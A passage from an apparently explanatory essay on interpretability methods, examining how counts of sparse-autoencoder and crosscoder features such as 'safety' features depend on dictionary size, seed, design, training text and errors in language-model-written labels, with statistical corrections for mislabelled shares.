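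Absorption makes the threshold matter even more. In the lock example, the general feature has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a padlock feature that has fully absorbed it. Two such narrow features, say for padlocks and safes, have a similarity of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, the general feature links five narrow ones into a single group, so the merged count is one. If the dictionary has split further and no longer has a general feature, the five stay separate and the merged count is five.

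Having similar directions is also a poor guide to whether features cover the same manifold. When Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping features for colours, days and temperatures, cosine similarity failed to recover the groups. Statistics on which features tend to be active together, or tend not to be, worked much better. Merging features this way might reduce a circle of hues to one unit. But Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping after training a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

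Another approach is to build the hierarchy into the dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest might have a lock feature but no room for a padlock feature, so the lock feature has to stay active on padlocks. Shi and colleagues report that in SAEBench, a large benchmark of sparse autoencoders, absorption got worse as dictionary size increased for every design except this one.

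A researcher could count only the features in the smallest nested dictionary. In the invented example, the counts might then stay at 2 and 10 whatever the size of the outer dictionary. That would make two comparisons more consistent, but the researcher still chooses the size of the inner dictionary, and a different size could give different shares. Shi and colleagues add that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance and does not show that the model uses it. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting also does not guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels.

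*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives each narrow feature an explicit parent and lets it be active only when the parent is. On GPT-2 small, this design had much less splitting and absorption than a TopK dictionary and about as much as Matryoshka. One could then count each parent and its children as one unit, provided the pairs make sense, but some do not. For example, one parent is active on time words such as "today" and "morning", but a feature active only alongside it responds to "Republican" and "Democrat". Cao and colleagues add a training term that requires parent and child to reconstruct the child's concept together. This makes sensible pairs more common, but they acknowledge that some bad pairs remain.

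Counting the children instead would bring back the original problem. During training, Cao and colleagues reassign inactive children to the parents with the highest accumulated loss, which are the ones that activate often or reconstruct poorly. A safety feature could therefore gain children because harmful requests are common in the training text, even if the model distinguishes no more kinds of harm than before.

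## How counts change with dictionary size, seed and training text

Splitting and absorption explain why a count should depend on the dictionary, but not how much. To measure that, a researcher has to keep the language model fixed and change only the dictionary's size, seed, design or training text. Several studies have done this, mostly for other purposes, and some of the resulting changes in category counts are much larger than the published differences between models.

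### One set of models, three dictionary sizes

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Ruhaan Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B: one on language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), one on school mathematics, one on refusing harmful requests and one on calling software tools. Chopra then examined the changes with ready-made Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 features. The procedure has four steps:

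1. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same text, and find the main directions of the change.
2. Push the original activations a typical distance along each direction, and record which features switch on or off.
3. Flag each direction that switches unusually many features, meaning more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average.
4. For each flagged direction, take the ten features that switch most often, and have GPT-5.4-mini sort them into seven categories by their labels.

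The "collateral" category holds features unrelated to anything an assistant does, such as features for trivia about particular people and places. Chopra interprets a large share of collateral features as a sign that fine-tuning disturbs parts of the model it was not meant to change. The table gives this share at layer 22 of 26.

| Fine-tuning task | 16k dictionary | 65k dictionary | 262k dictionary |
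|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 13 of 50 (26%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Refusing harmful requests | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| School mathematics | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 10 of 30 (33.3%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Language inference | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Within a row, the models are the same and only the dictionary differs. Yet the tool-calling share falls from 17 of 40 to 6 of 50. That is a 72 percent drop, more than twice the size of the safety gain reported for SimPO. A test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.001 for this drop, so a difference can be statistically significant and still come from the dictionary.

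Using one dictionary for every model does not solve the problem, because the dictionary's size can change which kind of fine-tuning appears to do the most collateral damage. Language inference has the lowest collateral share of the four tasks in the smallest dictionary and the highest in the largest, although its shares are based on only ten features each.

Chopra suggests that small dictionaries have to pack unrelated concepts into one feature, and that larger ones separate them. This is plausible for layer 22, but layer 7 has no such trend. As the dictionary grows, the collateral share at layer 7 rises from 30 to 50 percent for mathematics, and for tool calling it falls from 70 to 30 percent and then rises to 40 percent. Chopra uses the largest dictionary for the main results, partly because it usually gives the lowest collateral share at layer 22, which is a cautious choice when arguing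 that collateral damage exists. But the share might fall further in a dictionary of a million features, so neither 12 percent nor 42.5 percent is a property of the tool-calling model.

### Thirty features or three directions

The totals in the table are all multiples of ten because the procedure keeps ten features for each flagged direction. If it kept twenty, every total would double.

This matters for one of Chopra's main conclusions, that safety training, unlike the other three tasks, disrupts early layers more than late ones. The evidence is a count of 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, which amounts to three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

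Even the three directions are doubtful. Chopra keeps only enough directions to explain 90 percent of the change in activations, up to a maximum of 50. In the safety run at layer 7, the first direction alone explains 89.3 percent, so the procedure probably needed very few others. Three directions could pass the cutoff of 1.5 standard deviations above the average only if there were at least ten in all, and it is more likely that there were only three. Among three values, none can be that far above the average, and when no direction passes the cutoff, the procedure takes the top five, or in this case all three. The higher count at layer 7 would then reflect how concentrated the change was rather than how large it was. This would also explain why the count is 30 in all three dictionaries, since the directions come from the activations and do not depend on the dictionary.

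In the same study, Chopra measured change more directly, by comparing the features' activations before and after fine-tuning, and got the opposite result. On the similarity scale used, 1 means no change. With the largest dictionary, similarity after safety training was 0.90 at layer 7 and 0.71 at layer 22, so the later layer changed more. At layer 7, the safety model had changed about as much as the mathematics model (0.89) and slightly less than the language-inference model (0.87).

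### Runs that differ only in their seed

A study can state its choice of dictionary size, but the seed is arbitrary, and most studies use only one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features between the two runs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

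By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42 percent of their features, and two dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and those with more active features per token, and it rose with longer training.

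Features that fail to recur can still be meaningful. For example, one responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label had a detection score of 0.87, meaning that a language model given only the label could usually identify which texts activate the feature. Yet the feature it was paired with in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. A count based on either run would therefore include meaningful features that are missing from the other.

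In a much larger test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. For each feature in one run, they checked how many of the other 95 runs had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52 percent of features recurred in at least 95 percent of the runs, and 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent of them. On average, a feature had a 75 percent chance of appearing in another run.

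This result is more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and partly because only the decoder directions had to match. Gerasimov and colleagues also found fewer unstable features in a more modern model, Gemma-2 2B, where between 0.5 and 4 percent of features almost never recurred, depending on the layer and dictionary size. But in one setting, layer 7 of Pythia 160M, the unstable fraction rose from 6 to 47 percent when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features.

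Neither study sorted the features of each run into categories, so neither shows how much a category's count varies. A rough estimate is possible if each feature has its own chance of appearing in a run, independently of the others. For a category with n features that recur with average probability p, the standard deviation of the count across runs is then about

√(n(1 − p))

For the 18 safety features of the instruction-tuned Gemma, this spread is √4.5, or 2.1, with a p of 0.75, and 3.5 with a p of 0.30. Both values are larger than the one-feature difference between the instruction-tuned and SimPO models. The real spread could be smaller, because a similar feature may replace a missing one, or larger, if related features tend to appear and disappear together. The estimate also uses rates from ordinary autoencoders, and model-specific features may be less stable, as Jiralerspong and Bricken's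 results from three seeds suggest.

### Stability and sparsity

The effect of the seed depends on how the dictionary enforces sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues compared five designs on the same layer of GPT-2. Three were the L1 penalty, TopK and BatchTopK. The other two were JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity limits. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

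| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Almost never recur | Almost always recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Training with an L1 penalty gives the most reproducible dictionaries but also the least accurate ones. Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap between dictionaries trained this way. When used to compare two models, L1 crosscoders often assign shared features to only one of them. A researcher who switches to BatchTopK to avoid that error may get a list of features that varies more from run to run, if crosscoders behave like ordinary autoencoders in this respect.

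As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text for their TopK dictionaries from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable fraction fell and then levelled off at about 8 percent.

### What the unstable features are like

A feature count gives every feature the same weight, but there is good evidence that unstable features hardly matter. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Even so, removing the unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions of the next token, while removing the stable ones did much more.

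The unstable features are also unevenly spread over topics. The word "substring" appears in 39 percent of unstable labels and 11 percent of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4 percent of unstable labels and 32 percent of stable ones. GPT-5 correctly classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone in 88 of 100 cases. Counts for spelling and word-fragment categories will therefore probably vary more between runs than counts for phrase or topic categories, and a single margin of error for the whole table would be misleading.

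Individual unstable features rarely recur, but together they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions of the unstable features in one run and found that these described the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. They reproduced this pattern with artificial data containing 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space, of which 80 had generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the other 20 had only about a 25 percent chance of recurring, because the dictionaries divided much the same plane differently each time.

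Two runs can therefore locate a concept in the same region and still split it into features with different labels, which may fall into different categories. Comparing the regions would be more reliable than comparing individual features. However, Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

They also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those features recurred across seeds, but many still got labels with high detection scores. A good label therefore doesn't show on its own that a feature reflects something the model has learned, so it helps to also check whether the feature recurs.

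### The amount and kind of training text

The text used to train a dictionary is another choice independent of the model under study. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Only 2 percent of the features strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did at 50 million. Yet the 50-million-token dictionary reconstructed the activations about as well as the reference. Good reconstruction, the usual sign of a successful training run, therefore does not guarantee that another successful run would produce the same features.

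Ghosh and colleagues also varied which activations the dictionary learned from. When they chose activations that were as different from one another as possible, instead of choosing at random, the features had better detection scores in 79 percent of comparisons, but the reconstruction was worse. A count of only the features with good labels could therefore rise because the sampling method changed.

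*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* took a public dictionary of 131,072 features for Llama 3.1 8B and trained it further on 654 million tokens, half from safety datasets and half from general text. The number of "safety features" rose 8 percent, from 54,390 to 58,729, although Llama had not changed. On a second set of prompts, the number rose 11 percent, from 30,861 to 34,367.

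These totals are so large because of how the study defines a safety feature. For each feature, the researchers measure the fraction p of prompts that activate it, once in a safety dataset and once in Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The score is the difference in log-odds:

score = ln(p_safe / (1 − p_safe)) − ln(p_general / (1 − p_general))

Any feature with a score above zero counts as a safety feature. A feature active on 3 percent of the safety prompts and 2 percent of the ordinary ones would qualify, whatever it represents. By this definition, 41 percent of the features in the original dictionary are safety features. The researchers read the labels of the 50 highest-scoring features and judged ten to be generic, including one for pedicures and other beauty treatments. When they had a language model pick out safety features by their labels instead, it chose 11,470.

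The definition makes the totals unsuitable as a measure of what Llama represents. The researchers instead want to select varied training prompts, and they acknowledge that the set contains irrelevant features, which they consider less harmful than missing a risk. The increase is still informative because the same definition applies before and after the extra training. The dictionary's explained variance on safety text rose from 73 to 84 percent, and the new entries include features for money laundering, Ponzi schemes and prompts that tell a chatbot to enter "Developer Mode". More safety text in training produced more safety features, as expected from the account of splitting.

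The set of safety features changed by more than the net increase. Of the 58,729 features, 11,776 occupy slots that did not count as safety features before, so given the net increase, 7,437 other slots must have dropped out. Many features also changed direction during the extra training, so a slot that stayed in the set may now represent something else.

### A different design, ten times the count

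The largest changes come from redesigning the dictionary. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) worked with crosscoders that read eight layers of a single model instead of two models. They found that most features in a standard crosscoder of this kind depend on only one or two layers. Their version builds each feature's directions from components shared by all layers, and randomly hides some layers during training so that features cannot rely on just one.

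They had GPT-4o-mini read the tokens that most strongly activate each feature and score them from 0 to 1 for shared meaning and, separately, for surface patterns such as digits or punctuation. A feature counts as "semantic" if it scores above 0.7 for meaning and below 0.3 for surface patterns, and as "surface" if the reverse is true. Both designs had 16,384 features. The percentages below are the share of features in these two groups that are semantic.

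| Model | Semantic features, standard crosscoder | Semantic features, fmxcoder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 160 (5%) | 2,045 (26%) |
| Pythia-410M | 128 (4%) | 1,324 (13%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 (4%) | 1,195 (12%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 405 (6%) | 3,319 (44%) |

Switching from the standard crosscoder to the new design raises the counts three- to thirteenfold. The shares rise too, so dividing by the total does not remove the effect. The ranking of the models also changes. Pythia-1.4B has roughly ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Small has fewer than half as many semantic features as Pythia-1.4B with the standard crosscoder, but 1.7 times as many with the new design.

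Demou and colleagues reasonably use these counts to compare dictionaries. Their design reconstructs activations with 25 to 50 percent less error than the standard crosscoder, so its features may well give a better picture of the models. But a later design could raise the counts again. The researchers trained each version only once per model, and they say GPT-4o-mini is not always reliable at distinguishing meaning from surface patterns. Neither weakness seems likely to account for a tenfold difference.

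Even with one dictionary design, the count depends on which layer the dictionary is trained on. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) call a feature semantic if the output tokens it promotes most are closely related. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of such features rises from almost zero in the first layers to more than 50 percent in the last. When they judged features by the input tokens that activate them instead, the share was highest in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. The SimPO study used only layer 20 of Gemma-2-9b, and another layer might have given different percentages.

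### Reporting a spread for each category

Researchers who treat feature counts as facts about a model should therefore repeat the whole count with several seeds and at least two or three dictionary sizes. Differences between seeds are noise, so they can be summarised with an average and a standard deviation for each category. Results for each dictionary size should be reported side by side, because they can follow a trend that averaging would hide, as the collateral share does at layer 22. A gap between two models is convincing only if it has the same sign at every size.

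Some work on dictionaries already comes close to this standard. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports results for three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, with means and standard deviations across seeds. In the smallest and sparsest setting, Matryoshka dictionaries, which reduce absorption, were less consistent across seeds than TopK ones, scoring 0.67 against 0.78 on one measure and 0.71 against 0.84 on another. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures of agreement between seeds, ranging from the average similarity of each feature's closest match to the stricter test of Paulo and Belrose. Any of these could accompany a table of category counts, although the spread in each category's count is more informative.

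Public collections such as Gemma Scope 2 include several dictionary sizes, so checking the effect of size requires only more labelling and sorting. These collections may not help with checking the effect of the seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. For a comparison like the SimPO study, testing three seeds at each of three sizes would mean training nine crosscoders for each pair of models instead of one. Labelling would add little work, because each of the published crosscoders yielded only about a hundred model-specific features.

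If training nine crosscoders takes too much compute, a researcher could combine a few runs into one dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and trained the result briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. Counts based on it should depend less on the seed, but they would still depend on the choice to keep 16,384 features.

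## Errors in labels written by a language model

Even a feature that recurs in every training run can be put in the wrong category, because a language model labels it after reading a few dozen excerpts. Such errors make a real difference between the two models being compared look smaller if they are equally common for both, but can create a difference where there is none if they are more common for one.

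### How labels go wrong

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested public features of Llama 3.1 8B on new sentences. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the features' labels. One feature, labelled "references to coffee", also activates on "coffin". When they suppressed it, Llama finished a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature apparently responds to the letters "coff". Another feature, labelled as being about Morocco, responds to "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals".

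Labelling errors can inflate a count of safety features. One feature has the label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", which a language model could easily sort under safety, but the feature is also strongly active on text about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a picture. Another has a label about accountability and oversight in institutions, but it is active on 94 percent of all tokens, so it can hardly represent oversight. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and also found labels that held up well, such as one for regret and sadness, so their work does not give an error rate.

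Labels can also be too narrow if the labelling model is given only the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly, as Claude was in the SimPO study. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that labels scored significantly lower on randomly chosen text than on a mixture that included such excerpts.

Other labels are too vague to tell features apart. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in one layer of Llama, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". They chose ten words or phrases to fit each label, but these did not reliably activate the matching feature more than the other four.

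The labels also describe only what activates a feature, not how it affects the model's answer. A lock feature would have the same label whether it pushes the model towards explaining or refusing.

### Labels for abilities

Labels such as "reasoning" are especially risky, because text that demonstrates an ability usually has its own vocabulary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features in the usual way, by taking the 100 whose activations differed most between step-by-step reasoning and other text. They then took text without any reasoning and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45 to 90 percent of the features.

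For the remaining features, a language model wrote text that activated them but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate them. No feature passed every test. The standard was strict, since a feature had to respond to reasoning however it was worded, and some of the rejected features may still track part of the reasoning process.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for this result. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue word such as "wait", which has strength 3 in a single direction. The reasoning itself also has an overall strength of 3, but it is spread over 100 directions in a way that varies from text to text, so its strength in each direction is about 0.3. An L1 penalty with λ = 1 shrinks each activation by 0.5, which leaves the cue at 2.5 but eliminates about nine in ten of the reasoning directions. Most of the features counted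 as "reasoning" may therefore be features for cue words.

### How often labels fit

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate in *DECODE* how many labels are right. They used a public dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma-2-9b, the model family in the SimPO study, and collected three labels for each feature from three language models. Three interpretability researchers then each spent about two hours judging features, and a classifier extended each researcher's judgments to the rest of the dictionary.

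By this estimate, the labels fit 45 to 51 percent of the features. Another 43 to 46 percent had no coherent pattern to describe, and 5 to 9 percent had a pattern that the labels missed. A better labelling model would therefore fix only a small part of the problem. Each feature without a pattern still had three labels, so a study that sorts features by label would assign it to a category anyway.

These percentages are uncertain because the classifier's judgments often disagreed with a more careful reading of 233 features. The researchers also agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 to 0.66 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One rejected the description "missing" for a feature, then changed the verdict after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". All three researchers still found that features without a pattern were by far the most common kind of failure.

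Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the researchers with a rule based on automatic label scores. The rule classified 58 percent of the patternless features as "well-explained".

### What label scores measure

The simplest automatic check of a label is the detection score. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), this score in SAEBench is the share of correct guesses about which unseen excerpts activate the feature.

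The texts that do not activate the feature are usually chosen at random, which makes the test easy. Almost any label that mentions locks will distinguish an excerpt about padlocks from a pancake recipe. "Lock picking" and "lock repair" could therefore both score well for the same feature, although only "lock picking" would add to a count of safety-related features.

Another common check, called fuzzing, marks some tokens in each excerpt and asks a language model whether the marked tokens fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows how to pass this test without using the label. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features with their labels and scores, excerpts that activate a GPT-2 feature have 1.9 marked tokens on average, while non-activating excerpts have 3.6. A rule that only counts marked tokens, and is given the number in non-activating excerpts, reached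 96.9 percent accuracy, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models that read the labels.

Chen did not find that language models take this shortcut. Scores from one model, Llama 3.1 70B, hardly changed on new items that lacked the cue. The labels also carry information. In a separate test on ordinary web text, a model used the labels to predict each token's activation. Its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.33, but at only 0.01 when Chen shuffled the labels. But a score of 84 percent means little unless readers know what score is achievable without the label, so Chen recommends reporting both.

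Scores for individual features are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. Lasting differences between features accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in detection scores for Pythia and 7 percent for Apertus when new example texts were drawn from the same collection. They accounted for 75 and 85 percent when the texts stayed the same but the labelling model changed.

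The ten features with the best detection scores in one draw of example texts overlapped with the ten best in another no more than chance would predict. This matters for studies that discard low-scoring features. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken kept only exclusive features whose labels passed a detection test, and they might have kept a noticeably different set with other example texts.

Labels can score well even for a model with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues found this with GPT-2, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found it with larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained dictionaries on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained version, but the gap was wider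 for small models. The random copies' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while the trained models' features became more varied in later layers.

The dictionary for a model with random weights could include an accurately labelled feature for the word "bomb". A count of safety features would include that feature, even though the model cannot do anything useful.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues instead kept the trained language models and randomised the dictionaries. They fixed some of each dictionary's weights at random values, or let them move only slightly from those values. The labels for these dictionaries scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries.

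### How mislabelling changes a share

The effect of wrong labels on a category's share depends on two error rates. For a safety category, sensitivity (Se) is the fraction of true safety features that end up in it, and specificity (Sp) is the fraction of other features that stay out. If the true share is p, the observed share is

q = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The first term covers the safety features that the model labelled correctly, and the second covers the other features that it mislabelled as safety features. Medical researchers use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

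If both models have the same error rates, the second terms partly cancel in a comparison:

q_B − q_A = (Se + Sp − 1)(p_B − p_A)

The factor Se + Sp − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels unrelated to the truth. With Se = 0.8 and Sp = 0.95, J is 0.75, so a true difference of 5 percentage points would appear as 3.75. Equal error rates across the models therefore make a true difference harder to detect but do not create a false one. To detect true safety shares of 16.07 and 21.35 percent reliably, a researcher would need about 1,540 features per model, instead of the 855 needed with perfect labels.

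Unequal errors are more dangerous. In this invented example, 15 percent of each model's features truly concern safety, and only the specificity differs.

| Per 100 features | Model A (Sp = 0.95) | Model B (Sp = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| True safety features | 15 | 15 |
| Recognised as safety (Se = 0.8) | 12 | 12 |
| Other features wrongly called safety | 4.25 | 8.5 |
| Observed safety share | 16.25% | 20.5% |

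The observed share rises by 26 percent although the true share is the same. The published safety shares for the instruction-tuned and SimPO models, 16.07 and 21.35 percent, are close to these. About four extra mistakes in a list of 100 features would produce the gap. Specificity matters more than sensitivity here because most features are not about safety. A one-percentage-point change in specificity moves the observed share by 0.85 points, while the same change in sensitivity moves it by 0.15.

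### Why the error rates might differ

Boughorbel and colleagues used the same labelling procedure for both models, which should keep the error rates similar. But the features came from separate crosscoders, and one may have learned more features without a clear pattern. Suppose the labelling model wrongly labels as safety features 20 percent of the non-safety features without a clear pattern, but only 1 percent of those with one. Specificity would then be 0.95 if 21 percent of the non-safety features had no clear pattern, and 0.90 if 47 percent had none. Kim and colleagues estimated a share close to 47 percent for their Gemma dictionary.

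Features that combine several concepts could have the same effect, since one dangerous-sounding excerpt may be enough for the labelling model to give a feature a safety label. Language could also matter when researchers compare Llama with Qwen, because the labelling model may understand the English excerpts for Llama better than the Chinese excerpts for Qwen.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example of unequal errors, though from grading answers rather than labelling features. Mistral Large graded biology answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the grades showed it as 12.7 points less accurate, because Mistral graded Qwen's answers (J = 0.38) much more reliably than Gemma 3's (J = 0.09). A newer grader, Gemma 4 31B, also wrongly ranked Gemma 3 lower, by 11.5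 points.

High overall accuracy does not prevent this problem. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug trial in which AI annotators read medical notes for side effects. The true effect of the drug was 1.0 on their scale. An annotator with 85 percent accuracy and random errors led to an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were each 94 percent accurate, and their errors were mostly missed side effects. The estimate was 0.37 for the one that missed them mostly in treated patients and 1.43 for the one that missed them mostly in untreated patients.

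### Wrong conclusions from language-model labels

The largest test of how such errors affect research comes from social science, where researchers now use language models to label texts for topics, opinions or emotions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right on economics than another's, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

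Baumann and colleagues found that labels from the best models they tested led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, and labels from small models for about half. Missing a real effect was more common than finding one that didn't exist. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5 percent for detecting humour to more than 65 percent for some models when classifying ideology or the framing of an issue. The study did not cover features, but sorting them into "safety" or "reasoning" seems closer to classifying ideology or framing than to detecting humour.

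Careful prompting made little difference. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in risk, while the task accounted for 21 percent. Conclusions were least reliable near the usual significance threshold, where almost 70 percent were wrong. A dishonest researcher who chose freely among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt could have produced a false positive for 94 percent of the hypotheses with no true effect.

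Better models reduce the risk, so it would probably be below 31 percent with today's best. But the choice of model still matters. In a more recent study, Yang and Wang had eight language models score pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 from the original human scores. The model that agreed best with the human graders did not give the estimate closest to theirs.

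### Correcting a share

If the error rates are known, a researcher can solve the formula for the true share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 for both models, the corrected safety shares are 14.8 and 21.8 percent, and the gain grows from the published 33 percent to 48 percent. If the specificity for the SimPO model is 0.90 instead, its share becomes 16.2 percent and the gain shrinks to 10 percent. A correction based on guessed error rates is therefore unreliable. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to estimate these rates from a calibration set, which here would be a sample of features that people have also labelled.

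Measuring the error rates once and using them for both models can reverse the result. In Fiedler's biology example, this turned Gemma's true lead of 4.8 points into an apparent deficit of 33 points. With separate rates for each model, the estimate was close to zero, but its 95 percent interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The correction divides by J, which was very small for Gemma's answers, so it also magnified random error.

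Prediction-powered inference is less fragile because it starts from the human labels. In the notation of this section, its improved version, PPI++, estimates the share as

p = h + λ(q_unread − q_read)

Here h is the safety share among the features that people have read, as judged by those people. The two values of q are the safety shares according to the language model's labels, first for the unread features and then for the read ones. λ sets how much weight the model's labels get. When these labels are poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. In the biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points.

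Design-based supervised learning corrects each label separately by adding the difference between the human label and the model's, divided by the probability that a person would read that feature. Suppose people read a random half of the list and reject the model's safety label on one feature. That feature then counts as 1 + (0 − 1)/0.5 = −1, which offsets a similar mistake that probably went unnoticed in the unread half. Baumann and colleagues found that this method and a similar one reduced false positives to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

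These methods gain little with only about a hundred features. The next table assumes a list of 100 features with a true safety share of 15 percent, and labels with Se = 0.8 and Sp = 0.95. In all but the first and last rows, a person has read a random 50 of the features.

| Method | Standard error of the share |
|---|---|
| Language-model labels, uncorrected | 3.7 points, plus a bias of 1.25 |
| Human labels for 50 features, ignoring the language model | 5.0 points |
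| Rogan–Gladen | 4.9 points |
| PPI++ | 4.3 points |
| Human labels for all 100 features | 3.6 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction is barely better than ignoring the language model's labels. PPI++ does somewhat better, but its standard error for a difference between two such lists would be 6.1 points, more than the published safety gap of 5.3. Baumann and colleagues likewise found that using 100 human labels alone often protected best against false positives.

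People can label every feature in a study of this size. In the test by Kim and colleagues, the researchers took slightly less than a minute per feature to judge whether the labels fit. At that speed, one person could read all 205 features from the two SimPO lists in about three hours. The more careful reading of 233 features took about eight hours.

Human labels have errors too, and some features are ambiguous. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, estimate how much of a language model's error comes from the task itself by giving a second group of people the same instructions. If these people disagree with the reference labels in 10 percent of cases and the model does in 15 percent, the method attributes 10/(10 + 15), or 40 percent, of the model's errors to the task. That is 6 of the 15 percentage points, so a better model could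 remove only the other 9. The method is designed for ratings on an ordered scale, so it would need adapting for categories of features.

Corrections are more useful for long lists. With 5,000 features and the same error rates, a person who reads a random 300 and applies PPI++ gets about the same precision as one who reads 600 without it.

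## How the choice of categories shapes the result

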